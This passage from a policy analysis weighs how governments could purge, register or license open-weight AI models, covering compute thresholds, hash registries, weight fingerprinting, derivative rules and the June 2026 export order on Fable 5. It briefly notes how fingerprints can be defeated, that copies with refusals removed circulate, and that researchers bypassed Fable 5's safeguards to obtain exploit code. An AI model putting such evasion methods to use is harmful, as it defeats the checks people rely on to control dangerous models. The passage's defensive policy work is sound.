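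Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) estimates a rate of about tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. It attributes much of this to better data, including text written by stronger models. Some of the rest may come from methods that help more as training runs get larger. In one comparison, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

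Such gains might slow under a ban, because developers could no longer increase the size of their runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* could account for less than a hundredfold gain at small scales between 2012 and 2023, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which capabilities stop improving once compute stops growing, but adds that researchers facing a long-term limit might learn to make much better use of small runs.

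This matters for a purge because new legal models could replace the ones people had deleted. A developer could match DeepSeek-V4-Pro within MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP after about two years if training efficiency improved threefold a year, or after about one year if it improved tenfold. Inspectors could refuse to approve the training run or its methods, but if they approved both, purging DeepSeek-V4-Pro would have achieved little beyond a delay.

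### Progress in using old models

Nobody has a reliable yearly rate for improvements to released models. Epoch AI found one published figure for post-training, a threefold gain each year, which Anthropic called an informal estimate and did not explain. If that rate applied to the combined margin, the example's threshold would fall to 8 × 10²¹ after five years instead of 6 × 10²², and even the smallest K2-Horizon would become illegal in the fourth year. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues asked researchers to track this rate, partly to help design safety buffers.

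The effect of hardware progress is easier to estimate. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year over six decades, a rate that gives 7.6-fold growth over five years. If 14 to 25 times the inference compute can replace a factor of ten in training compute, as the figures for reasoning models suggested, five years of cheaper hardware would have the same effect as a four- to sixfold increase in training compute. That is a large part of any margin, though the gain would be smaller on tasks where scores level off.

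### What a research ban would slow

Scher and colleagues would restrict research into training methods and work on the design and manufacture of AI chips. The chip restrictions look easiest to enforce because so few companies can do the work. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all of the most advanced ones.

Research on large training runs is harder to police, but it still takes expensive experiments and scarce skills. The draft estimates that top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to interview many of them. Fine-tuning research is much easier to hide. The s1 experiment would not have needed a registered cluster, and people can work on scaffolds without training anything.

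A research ban would therefore probably slow the development of new models more than it slowed improvements in the use of old ones. The earlier treaty text on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website is meant to cover more. It would restrict improvements in frontier methods that would raise the efficiency of AI "development, deployment, or use". Even a broad prohibition would be hard to enforce against a programmer who tries new scaffolds at home. If released models could do the research themselves, interviewing human researchers would help enforcement even less.

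### Three ways to set the line

A fixed threshold is the easiest to follow. But if legislators want it to remain safe for five years, they have to allow for five years of expected progress from the start. In the example, that means setting it at 6 × 10²² and purging Phi-4, even though Phi-4 would be safe for at least another year. If they set it at 2 × 10²⁴, some of the permitted models may become dangerous within months.

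Legislators could also publish a schedule, such as halving the limit every January. A business using Llama 3.1-8B would know it had one year to find a replacement, and one using Phi-4 would know it had two. But the schedule might lower the limit too quickly or too slowly. If nobody found better methods, people would delete harmless models for no reason. If the methods tripled in value every year, the limit would be more than three times too high by the third year.

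If the threshold were adjustable, a technical body would change it when it had evidence for doing so. For new models, Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) discusses both having regulators revise a fixed value and having the value change automatically by a rule. It points out that a threshold may need to rise as well as fall, and that it could rise if, for example, society gets better at defending itself. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recommends a review at least once a year because controls can become too strict as well as too loose.

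An adjustable threshold lets the body use the most information, but holders can't plan around it. The body could reduce this problem by announcing what evidence would lead it to move the threshold, such as a cheap new method that lifts several permitted models above the danger level in repeated tests.

### MIRI's thirty-day rule

Under the MIRI draft, the technical body can propose changes to the FLOP thresholds for training, and any member of the executive council, initially just the United States and China, can veto them. If waiting would create a security risk, the director-general, who heads the technical body, can also use the thirty-day emergency power mentioned earlier to change the thresholds at once, but the change lapses if either government refuses to approve it.

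Scher and colleagues value the consensus requirement because it protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them, but it also makes permanent tightening difficult. For example, Chinese companies developed several of the strongest open-weight models, and China might veto a change that made those models illegal. The draft's review conferences, held every three years, would be far too infrequent to deal with a new scaffold.

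These thresholds cover training, so lowering them does not make anyone's stored copy illegal. The same emergency power would work badly in a law against possession, because a training run can resume after a thirty-day pause but a deleted model may be impossible to recover. Suppose the director-general lowered the threshold on 1 March and the council refused to approve the change, so the model became legal again on 31 March. A hospital that had obeyed would already have deleted its copy and might not find anyone still hosting the model. An emergency order could instead suspend hosting and use, and require deletion only if the council approved the change.

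### When lawful copies become unlawful

Lowering the threshold over time burdens people who have done nothing new. Someone who lawfully downloaded Phi-4 and left it on an old laptop could be breaking the law two years later. The accountancy firm would have to keep checking the limit, and might have to rebuild software that depended on its model. A law could reduce this burden by giving a long notice period, or by penalising only holders who had received a direct warning. It could also apply each reduction first to the companies that host the weights, because they are easier to notify. Whether each permission should expire even if the threshold stays the same is a separate choice.

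Lowering the line later would also do less good than setting it low at the start, because more copies would exist by then, and Barnett says that verifying whether somebody has deleted a model's weights is an unsolved problem. Raising the line is easier if the government has kept the files. This is a reason to start with a generous margin for the strongest models, at least for hosting, and raise the line if the feared improvements do not arrive. It is a weaker reason to purge models like Phi-4, whose expected danger depends on several years of guesses about methods nobody has found.

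## How would a registry of permitted models work?

People who have downloaded a model need to know whether they may keep it, but few can estimate its training compute or test it for hacking skills. With a registry of permitted models, officials would decide once for each model and publish the decision, and holders would only have to look up their file.

The main difficulty is the number of models. Hugging Face's *Models*, the catalogue of the largest website for sharing open models, listed 3,192,960 models in late October 2026. Many are altered versions of a few popular models. Alibaba's Qwen family alone has more than 170,000 derivatives, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a Chinese news report on the site's latest figures.

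### From application to removal

A developer would normally apply to register its own model. Since some developers no longer exist or have no reason to help, the law would also have to let anyone who uses or hosts a model apply. The accountancy firm, for example, could nominate the model it downloaded without taking responsibility for how the developer trained it. Officials could also enter popular models themselves. In March, Hugging Face (2026) reported that the 200 most downloaded models accounted for 49.6% of all downloads, so a small staff could cover about half of all downloads before anybody applied.

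The applicant would submit the weights, the release date and the name of any earlier model that the developer had built on. Developers could also report how much compute they used for training and provide records of the training data. Other applicants wouldn't have this information, so officials would rely mainly on their own tests.

Some models need less scrutiny than others. In *LawAI’s comments on the Draft Report*, a response to a Californian policy study, Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025) point out that an exemption can be automatic or require a review, and that the applicant, an outside certifier or a regulator can decide whether it applies. A registry could accept an applicant's own statement that a tiny translation model qualifies, but require government tests for a model like GLM-5.3.

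After approving a model, officials would publish an identifier for each of its files. Hosting companies would check uploads against the registry and refuse any file that did not match. Companies that rent out AI chips could do the same before running a customer's model.

The registry could list models without recording who has them. This would protect people's privacy, but officials could not contact holders if a model lost its permission. Instead, hosting sites could warn people who had downloaded it while logged in, and the programs that run models could check the list whenever they load a file.

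To remove an entry, officials would publish their evidence, suspend hosting and hear objections before ordering anyone to delete the model. They would also have to decide what happens to its derivatives. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) describes one IBM model with 146 derivatives in a family tree spanning five generations. Officials could find such a family quickly if every entry listed its parent model, but according to *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), over 60% of the models on Hugging Face currently lack this information.

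### Hashes and the choice of list

The simplest identifier is a cryptographic hash, a short code that a program calculates from the whole contents of a file. Anyone with an identical file gets the same code. With a common method called SHA-256, nobody knows how to make two different files with the same code. Changing a single weight changes about half of the code's 256 bits, so comparing the codes doesn't reveal that the two files are nearly the same. The code also changes if somebody compresses the model or saves it in another format.

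Hashes work reasonably well for a list of permitted models, although some harmless users would break the law, such as a hobbyist who converted a permitted model to run on a laptop. They work very badly for a list of banned models, because changing one weight in a trillion would give a banned model a new hash and make it legal.

A list of forbidden models might name only a few dozen strong ones, and most people would never have to consult it. But officials would have to find each dangerous model before they could ban it. With a list of permitted models, delay would instead hurt the users of harmless models, who would have to stop using them until officials approved them.

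A law could combine the two lists and exempt most small models from both. Among models of known size, those with fewer than one billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads to date, and those with more than 100 billion account for 1%, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业* (2026), a report on Hugging Face's summer figures. Officials could exempt the smallest models, require larger ones to register, and ban by name any that failed the tests. They would still need the power to ban a small model, because distillation can make one stronger than its size suggests.

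### Recognising altered copies

Altering a model usually leaves most of its weights close to their original values, so researchers can compare the weights of two models to test whether one came from the other. This method is called fingerprinting.

Bin Adil and Aamir built a fingerprinting tool that reads only 100–300 megabytes of a roughly 15-gigabyte model. It compares, among other things, how widely the weights vary in each layer and how closely a sample of them matches the corresponding weights in a possible parent. They tested it on 13 derivatives whose developers had documented the parent, and it picked the right parent every time. It also made no false matches in 107 comparisons between unrelated models.

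With so few comparisons, the true rate of false matches could be as high as 2.8% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, officials who compared 100,000 unrelated models with one banned model would get 2,800 false matches. They could use the tool to choose which models to inspect, but they would need more evidence before ordering anyone to delete one.

Most compressed copies are easy to recognise. A four-bit copy of the open model Mistral-7B had a similarity of 0.998 with the original, while an unrelated model of the same shape had 0.003. Merged models are harder, but the tool can sometimes work out which models were combined and in what proportions. Given a list of possible parents, it estimated each model's share of a three-model merge to within 0.011 of the published figure, but an inspector may not have such a list. The tool also found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose developer had expanded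 an existing model from 32 layers to 48.

Heavy fine-tuning weakens some fingerprints. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports that two of the weight-based methods it compares gave clearly lower similarity for some fine-tuned models. Another method, TrFP, gave scores close to the maximum of 1 for all the fine-tuned models and remained stable for all the pruned ones.

Officials sometimes can't see the weights, for instance when a company only rents out access to a model. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test for this situation that gives two models the same random prompts and checks whether they produce the same next token more often than unrelated models do. In trials on more than 600 models, the test found 80–90% of the real derivatives, and 90–95% of the matches it reported were correct. If it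 did equally well on Qwen's 170,000 derivatives, it would miss between 17,000 and 34,000 of them. The models in the trials had at most four billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the largest models.

*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that narrows a search to a short list of likely relatives. When a model had two true relatives among 50 candidates, the lists averaged 2.1 models and achieved 96% coverage. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) tries to distinguish models that share a base from those that merely belong to the same series. A registry would need to make this distinction if it permitted the smallest Llama 3.1 model but banned the largest, since Meta trained them separately.

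Some fingerprints are least reliable for copies whose safety training has been broken, which are the ones officials would most want to find. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a model from the internal patterns that make it refuse harmful requests. This method worked well on 76 derivatives and survived fine-tuning, compression and merging, but it is vulnerable to attacks that break the safety training. Such copies are popular. Four of the thirty models trending on Hugging Face in late October had names indicating that someone had removed their refusals.

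Most of these tests also involved people who weren't trying to hide anything. Someone who wanted to disguise a model could rearrange its internal parts so that it worked exactly as before but its weights no longer lined up with the original's. This defeats three of the four kinds of comparison that Bin Adil and Aamir use. The fourth should survive it, but they warn that attackers have beaten fingerprints that researchers thought were robust. No comparison of weights can detect distillation, because the student model inherits none of the teacher's weights.

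Developers would dispute some of the findings. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, which an anonymous group published in July 2025, argued that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro model from one of Alibaba's Qwen models. The two had a similarity of 0.927 on one measure, compared with roughly 0.3–0.7 for unrelated models. Huawei denied the claim, and no neutral body was able to rerun the analysis. In a purge, a dispute like this could determine whether thousands of people had to delete a model, so the registry would need its own laboratory and a way to appeal.

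### Three rules for derivatives

Lawmakers would have to decide whether a derivative of a permitted model should be legal, even if a test could establish lineage perfectly. The permission could extend to all derivatives, to none, or only to those with small changes. The table shows how each rule would treat three altered models, assuming the registry lists only the originals.

| Rule | Accountancy firm's fine-tuned model | Hobbyist's compressed copy | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
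|---|---|---|---|
| All inherit | legal | legal | legal |
| None inherit | illegal until registered | illegal until registered | illegal until registered |
| Small changes inherit | probably legal | legal | probably needs its own entry |

If all derivatives inherited permission, ordinary users would hardly notice the registry. But approving Kimi K3 would also legalise Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is much better at hacking. Somebody could also train a weak permitted model on the outputs of a much stronger one. A lineage test would identify the permitted parent but would not reveal the new abilities. For merged models, the law could at least require that every parent be permitted.

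If modified versions of a permitted model did not inherit its permission, many people would have to apply or stop using their models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that fine-tuned models received 21% of downloads on Hugging Face, models with further pretraining 16%, and compressed models 4%. The number of models on the site grew by about 2,500 a day in the first seven months of 2026. If an official spent half an hour on each new model, the registry would need more than 150 people just to keep up. AI agents could add to the workload, since software identified as an agent created about one in seven new repositories on the site in September.

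The accountancy firm's model may also have memorised details from clients' tax returns, so sending the weights to a government office could breach confidentiality. The firm could avoid registering by keeping the original file unchanged, so that it still matches its hash, and storing the fine-tuning in a separate add-on file that the software combines with the original when it runs. This rule would achieve very little unless the law covered add-ons too.

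Letting a modified model inherit its parent's permission only if the changes are small seems the most workable option, but "small" is hard to define. A little fine-tuning can greatly improve some models, and the distance between two sets of weights is a poor guide to how differently the models behave. One fine-tuned version of Llama 2 had a similarity of 0.9998 with its parent, so close that Bin Adil and Aamir's tool mistook it for the same model in another format.

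Weil and colleagues suggest that a rule's purpose should determine how it treats related models. If a duty only produces repetitive paperwork, one filing can cover a group of similar models, but a rule meant to prevent a particular danger may have to extend to derivatives and distilled models. A registry could follow this by defining small changes by type. A permitted model that was compressed, converted to another format or lightly fine-tuned for the holder's own use would keep its permission. Anyone who wanted to publish a fine-tuned or merged model would have to register it, and officials would test the widely downloaded ones. About 1.5% of the repositories on Hugging Face, or some 44,000, receive 99.2% of the downloads. Dangerous private copies would escape this check, but their owners would be unlikely to register them under any rule.

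### The closed machine-gun registry

American law on machine guns shows what can happen when a government closes a registry to new entries. In 1968, an amnesty let owners register undeclared machine guns. Any they failed to register became contraband, and owners could not register them later, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives’ National Firearms*. Congress banned civilians from acquiring new machine guns on 19 May 1986. Those lawfully owned by that date remained legal, according to the firearms agency ATF. Owners may still sell them, but the agency must approve each transfer in advance.

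The number of these guns has slowly fallen. Small Arms Review's *182,619* reports that an audit in November 2007 counted 182,619 that civilians could buy and sell, and The Truth About Guns published an official count of 175,977 for February 2016. Prices have risen sharply. Boise Gun Club's *Machine Gun Ban (1986)* estimates that an M16 rifle cost about $1,200 before the ban and costs $25,000–40,000 now.

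Known crimes with registered machine guns are very rare. The usual example is a murder by an Ohio police officer in 1988. The registry may be only part of the reason, since registered owners pass background checks and could lose a valuable possession, while criminals can illegally convert ordinary guns instead.

A model registry could close to new entries on a fixed date, as the US machine gun registry did, but this would not make the listed models scarce. Each machine gun has a serial number and one owner at a time, so a closed registry limits how many people can have one. Anyone can copy a listed model at home, so requiring approval for each transfer would be pointless. The registry's effect would depend much more on which models officials admitted than on how they controlled transfers.

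### The chemicals inventory

The American chemicals inventory shows the risk of admitting everything that already exists. LIMSWiki's *Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976* explains that, under the Act, companies submitted the chemicals they already sold, and those on the resulting list could stay on the market without a review by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). NonToxicLab, a consumer website, counts roughly 62,000 of these chemicals and criticises the law for presuming them safe without evidence.

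The EPA could restrict a listed chemical only after building a strong case. In 1989 it banned most products containing asbestos, but a federal court overturned most of the ban two years later. Meanwhile, the inventory had grown to 85,000 chemicals by 2016, including many that companies no longer used. *Separating fact from fancy in the TSCA Inventory reset* (Denison, 2016) gives their presence as the reason for sorting out the inventory.

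Congress reformed the law that year. *EPA Updates TSCA Chemical Inventory List for First Time in 40 Years* explains that the EPA now has to evaluate existing chemicals. Companies also had to report which ones they had made, imported or processed in the previous ten years. Of the 86,228 chemicals on the updated inventory, only 40,655 (47%) were active, according to JD Supra. Since August 2019, the EPA's *TSCA Inventory Notification (Active-Inactive) Rule* has required companies to notify the agency before bringing an inactive chemical back into commerce.

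The same approach would suit a model registry. On Hugging Face, 85.6% of models have had fewer than 200 total downloads. Officials could mark these inactive and test one only if somebody wanted to distribute it more widely. There are probably few enough strong original models to test each one before admitting it, because developing a frontier model takes thousands of expensive chips, as Scher and colleagues note. Testing them should be a far smaller job than evaluating 62,000 chemicals.

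### China's list of AI services

China comes closest to having a working registry for AI. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public have had to file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China if it can influence public opinion. The agency publishes the names of the services it accepts and the companies behind them. A company whose app calls a listed model can usually complete a simpler registration with a local office.

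China's list covers services offered to the public, so a company that uses a model only internally does not have to file. A listing also doesn't identify a particular weights file. China's experience suggests that a government can keep a list of approved AI products and enforce it against companies with customers, but it offers little guidance on altered copies or files that people keep at home.

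### The cut-off date and the rush to release

If a registry accepted only models released before a certain date, developers might rush to release models before then. American gun makers did something similar in 1994, when Congress banned the manufacture of certain semi-automatic "assault weapons" and of magazines holding more than ten rounds. The Los Angeles Times (2017) calls the exemption for weapons and magazines made before 13 September 1994 one of the ban's loopholes.

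Christopher Koper, a criminologist who evaluated the ban for the Justice Department, found that prices of assault weapons rose substantially around when it became law. But manufacturers had made so many just beforehand that prices fell again in the following months. Koper's 2004 evaluation also found that criminals used assault weapons less in several cities, but did not find a similar fall for large magazines, of which people already owned millions. According to The Washington Times (2004), the evaluation predicted that if Congress merely discussed extending the ban to more weapons, makers would produce more of them and prices would rise.

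Gun makers earn money on every extra rifle they sell before a ban, but an AI company that sells access to a closed model would lose business by releasing the weights. Anthropic and OpenAI would therefore probably hold back, unless the ban was about to end their business anyway. Companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai already publish their best models, so they would lose little by releasing a new one early to keep it legal. They could publish the weights in an afternoon, even if the model was unfinished and had less safety testing than usual, and leave other people to improve it.

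There is no good test of this yet. 凤凰网 reports that Thinking Machines, Meta, Nvidia and Reflection AI all released prominent open models in the autumn of 2026, after the summer's dispute over open weights. But competition with Chinese developers is enough to explain these releases.

Legislators could reduce the rush to release models before the cut-off by backdating it to the day they announced the bill, or earlier. A developer that released a model after the announcement would have much less to gain, because it would know that people might soon have to delete the model. Backdating need not punish anyone for something that was legal at the time, as long as holders had a chance to delete the model before the ban took effect. But it could not retrieve weights released in the meantime, and it would not deter a developer who wanted to frustrate the ban.

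A backdated cut-off would also be unfair to some users. If Congress passed a ban in December 2026 with a cut-off of 1 November, businesses that had adopted Kimi K3.1 Pro in good faith would have to give it up because its weights came out three days after the cut-off. The problem would be much worse for a treaty that took two years to negotiate. Governments could reduce the unfairness by warning at the start of the talks that new releases might not qualify.

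Officials would need reliable proof of when each model came out, and could get it by recording the hashes of all public files on the main hosting sites on the day of the announcement. A developer could not add a model later and claim it had been there all along. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so even with ten files for each of Hugging Face's 3.2 million models, the record would fit in about a gigabyte.

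The cutoff date would matter less if models also had to pass a capability test. A company would then gain nothing lasting by rushing out a dangerous model, because the model would fail the test whatever its release date.

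## Who could keep models above the line, and on what terms?

Under licensed retention, a government that banned a model could still let a few named laboratories, hospitals, companies or agencies keep a copy, subject to conditions. Hosting sites would take the model down, and the public would have to delete it.

Some applicants would have a better case than others. A government testing laboratory needs banned models to test whether new methods have made them more dangerous. University researchers need the weights of capable models to study how they work internally. A hospital's security team may want GLM-5.3 because criminals will still have it. A hospital that only wants a model to summarise patients' records has a weaker case, since a permitted model can probably do that. The accountancy firm would almost certainly have to switch to a permitted model.

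### The conditions

| Condition | What it might require | Main risk it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Use only for the work named in the licence | Hacking, weapons work or AI research |
| Secure storage | Encrypted weights, few staff with access | Theft and leaks |
| Monitored hardware | Running the model only on listed chips | Secret use on a larger scale |
| Logs | A record of prompts and outputs | Misuse by the holder's own staff |
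| No further training | No fine-tuning, and no training other models on the outputs | A more capable successor |
| Inspection | Visits and checks of the logs | False reports by the holder |
| Liability | Payment for harm that the holder's copy causes | Carelessness |

Secure storage would achieve little at first if the model had been public, because a thief wouldn't need to break into a hospital for a copy when thousands of other people had kept theirs. It would matter more if copies became harder to find, and it would matter from the start for any version the holder had improved. An inexpensive precaution is to limit how fast data can leave the building. At one megabyte a second, a thief would need more than nine days to send out a four-bit copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A thousand employees could still use the model at once, because text needs little bandwidth.

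The purpose condition is harder to enforce. A security team that looks for flaws in its own hospital's software will find flaws that also affect every other hospital using it. Inspectors would have to read the logs to see what the team did next, and the logs may contain patients' details. The law could require the logs to stay on the hospital's premises and let inspectors read samples there. Logs would also help to reveal distillation, since a request for a million worked solutions in mathematics probably has nothing to do with treating patients.

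A complete ban on training would stop some of the research that licences are meant to allow. For instance, a university can't test whether a safeguard survives fine-tuning without fine-tuning the model. Its licence could permit such experiments one at a time and require the university to delete the altered weights afterwards.

Liability depends on tracing harm to a particular holder, but an attack with GLM-5.3 may look the same whichever copy was used. Officials could give each holder a copy in which a few weights differ slightly, so that a leaked file could be traced to its source unless the leaker disguised it.

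Licence holders would at least have agreed to these terms in advance. Officials could inspect a university's server room under its licence, without the searches of private homes that make a general purge so unattractive.

### Holding the weights or using a host

Many applicants don't need the weights themselves. A supervised host could keep the model on its own servers and let approved users send it prompts. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that such users never see the weights, the architecture or the source code. They can't copy the model, and the host can cut them off at any time.

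A host can also give different users different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. The host of a banned open model could likewise give hospitals a heavily filtered version and vetted security teams a less filtered one.

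Filters disrupt harmless work too. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless, and a later update made them interrupt ordinary programming more often. A host would also see its users' confidential material, and if the host failed, all its users would lose the model at once.

Researchers who study a model's internal workings need more than its answers. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an American project led by Northeastern University, lets researchers observe and change what happens inside large open models on shared servers, so some of this work doesn't require a private copy of the model. A sensible law would probably give the weights only to a few testing laboratories and hosts, and require nearly everyone else to use the models through a host.

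### Smallpox

The World Health Organization (WHO) declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, but laboratories still had the virus. In 1978, Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, had died of smallpox she caught in a building that housed a smallpox laboratory. The WHO asked laboratories to destroy their stocks or hand them over, and by the mid-1980s only two acknowledged having any, one in the United States and one in the Soviet Union.

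The United States and Russia still keep the smallpox virus, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and at the Vector institute in Siberia. WHO teams inspect both sites every two years, and a WHO committee reviews any research that uses the live virus. A rule on derivatives bars any other laboratory from holding more than 20% of the virus's genome.

On 1 July 2014, workers clearing a cold-storage room at the US National Institutes of Health in Maryland found six glass vials of smallpox virus. The vials dated from around the 1950s, and the Food and Drug Administration had been in charge of the laboratory since 1972. Tests showed that the virus in two of the vials could still grow. Officials destroyed all six in February 2015 in front of WHO observers.

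Nobody seems to have hidden the vials. The American government supported the rules but overlooked its own stock for more than thirty years. A university that had used a banned model for two years would have copies in backups, on old laptops and in the folders of students who had left. A purge law should therefore let people report forgotten copies without punishment, or many will keep quiet.

Worse, the Soviet government may have been preparing to use the smallpox virus that the world had trusted it to keep. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme who moved to the United States in 1992, said the programme had produced smallpox by the tonne as a weapon. Inspections of one approved laboratory could not have revealed what the same government was doing elsewhere.

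### The one-tonne limit

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, places its tightest limits on the chemicals in Schedule 1, which include sarin, VX and mustard gas. A member state may hold these only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection against chemical weapons, and never more than one tonne in total. With small exceptions, it must make them at a single approved facility whose reaction vessels hold no more than 100 litres each. It must declare the facility, admit inspectors, and give 30 days' notice before transferring any of the chemicals to another member. It may not transfer them to non-members.

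One tonne is still a lot of nerve agent, but members had declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, and by July 2023 they had destroyed all of it under international supervision.

The failures came from weapons that states didn't declare. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but international investigators found that its government used sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun in 2017. Russia finished destroying its declared stock in September 2017. Six months later, somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in England with a Novichok nerve agent. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied it. Novichoks weren't added to the convention's Schedule 1 until 2020.

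A treaty could not usefully limit the quantity of weights a country holds, because one copy can become a thousand in an afternoon. It could instead cap the number of chips on which each country runs models above the line. At the speed assumed earlier for DeepSeek-V3, 1,000 H100s would process about 110 billion tokens a day. That would be enough for about 1,100 hospitals if each used 100 million tokens a day. It would also be enough for about 1,100 full-length attacks a day on AISI's simulated company network, so even with a cap, someone would still have to check what holders were doing.

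### When the copies are already public

Both precedents began with relatively few holders. Smallpox was in laboratories that mostly knew what they had, and governments owned nearly all of the chemical weapons. Inspectors could also confirm that mustard gas was gone by watching a furnace destroy it, but watching someone delete a model file doesn't confirm that the model is gone, because that person may have another copy.

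The smallpox system has become weaker as information has spread. In 2018, Canadian scientists reported building horsepox, a related virus, from pieces of DNA ordered by mail, for about $100,000. The smallpox genome is public, so a skilled group might not need to steal a vial. It would still need a laboratory and a lot of expertise, whereas someone with a model's weights needs only a computer that can run them.

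A licence for a published model would bind the people who apply for one, while others keep their downloaded copies without telling anyone. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only determines who can use it easily. A licence for GLM-5.3 would mostly determine who can use the model's capabilities easily.

Restricting models above the line could still limit their use considerably, even if some people kept hidden copies. Companies could no longer sell access to these models or build products on them, which would remove much of the income that pays for large clusters. The largest models need so much memory that serious users would often have to rent chips, and the rental company could ask to see a licence. Someone with a hidden copy could still run it slowly at home but would find it harder to run ten thousand agents.

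Making possession an offence would also help prosecutors. If the police searched a suspected hacker's computer and found a banned model set up to attack banks, they could act without waiting for an attack. The same offence could also apply to a student who had forgotten downloading a model, so the law should at least require that the person knew about the file.

A licence would also restrain the lawful, well-funded laboratories that worry opponents of superintelligence, because companies with offices and assets to lose would probably obey it.

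### The June 2026 order

The closest thing to sudden licensing of an AI model came in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after Anthropic released them. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a letter the department sent Anthropic on 12 June, requiring a licence for any export, re-export or transfer within a country. The requirement covered every foreign person worldwide, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for everyone. On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the order on 30 June,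 after Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The public regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

The two sides disagreed about the danger. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports David Sacks's account that the technique could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the flaws minor and already known. In later tests, the company found that every model it tried could reproduce the one exploit, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, from the same family as the open-weight Kimi K2. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the order removed only one source of the capability.

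The order worked within hours because Anthropic controlled the servers. Writing to Moonshot could not have stopped copies of Kimi K3 held by others. The government would have had to write to hosting sites, rental companies and every business it could find, and most private holders would never have received a letter.

Licensing also became a ban for Americans, whom the order didn't target, because Anthropic couldn't check who met the condition it was supposed to apply. A rule on open models could go wrong in the same way. If hosting sites had to confirm that each person downloading a model held a licence, and officials hadn't yet given them a way to check, the sites would remove the model. Except in a real emergency, officials should have the licences and the checking system ready before they restrict anything.

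The cut-off came without warning or a transition period, and CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, argues that it hurt people defending computer systems. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June and told the court that losing access threatened its survival. A purge of a popular open model would put many more businesses in this position, so existing users with a good case should be able to keep using it while officials consider their applications.

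In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) wants Congress to create an agency with a range of responses. A narrow flaw might require only a patch and monitoring, and a more serious one might require limited access and fuller logs. In an emergency, the agency would review the evidence within 72 hours and could then issue a temporary order. The order would lapse unless the agency produced an independently validated finding and a written decision within 30 days.

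Nobody can patch every copy of an open model, so the milder steps would have to be suspending downloads and then commercial use, with deletion as the last resort.

### Where export controls can still act

The June order relied on export law, which would be a poor basis for licensing published weights. The Harvard Law Review essay concludes that giving a foreigner the weights probably counts as an export, but letting them prompt a model probably doesn't. The export regulations have an exception for published software. A government that wanted to license possession of Kimi K3 would therefore need a new law.

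Export controls could still help at the chokepoints Khawam wants governments to use. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that these chokepoints have to be physical, because officials can track equipment by serial number.

Chip controls are the obvious way to limit the use of models that companies already have. The Commerce Department's November rule, which took effect on the 19th, requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also requires licences to send such chips to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries from which they might reach China, with an exception for qualifying American companies. A Chinese company with copies of every open model may still struggle to run or retrain the largest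 ones at scale.

A ban could use the same chokepoint at home by requiring data centres to check for a retention licence before running a banned model. This would be hard to apply when a customer rents bare chips and the data centre can't see which model is running. It also wouldn't cover people with their own hardware, but they are mostly small users who would be hard to license anyway.

Export controls can also apply before publication, while the developer still has the only copies of the weights. Rozenshtein calls the weights the cleanest fit for export law at that stage, though controlling them could block access for a company's foreign researchers.

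### Do licences favour large firms and governments?

A licence lets some people keep a model that others must delete. Secure rooms, logs and inspections cost roughly the same whether ten people use a model or ten thousand, so a large hospital group could afford them and a village clinic could not. Mishcon de Reya warns that restricting access may favour large AI companies without stopping sophisticated attackers.

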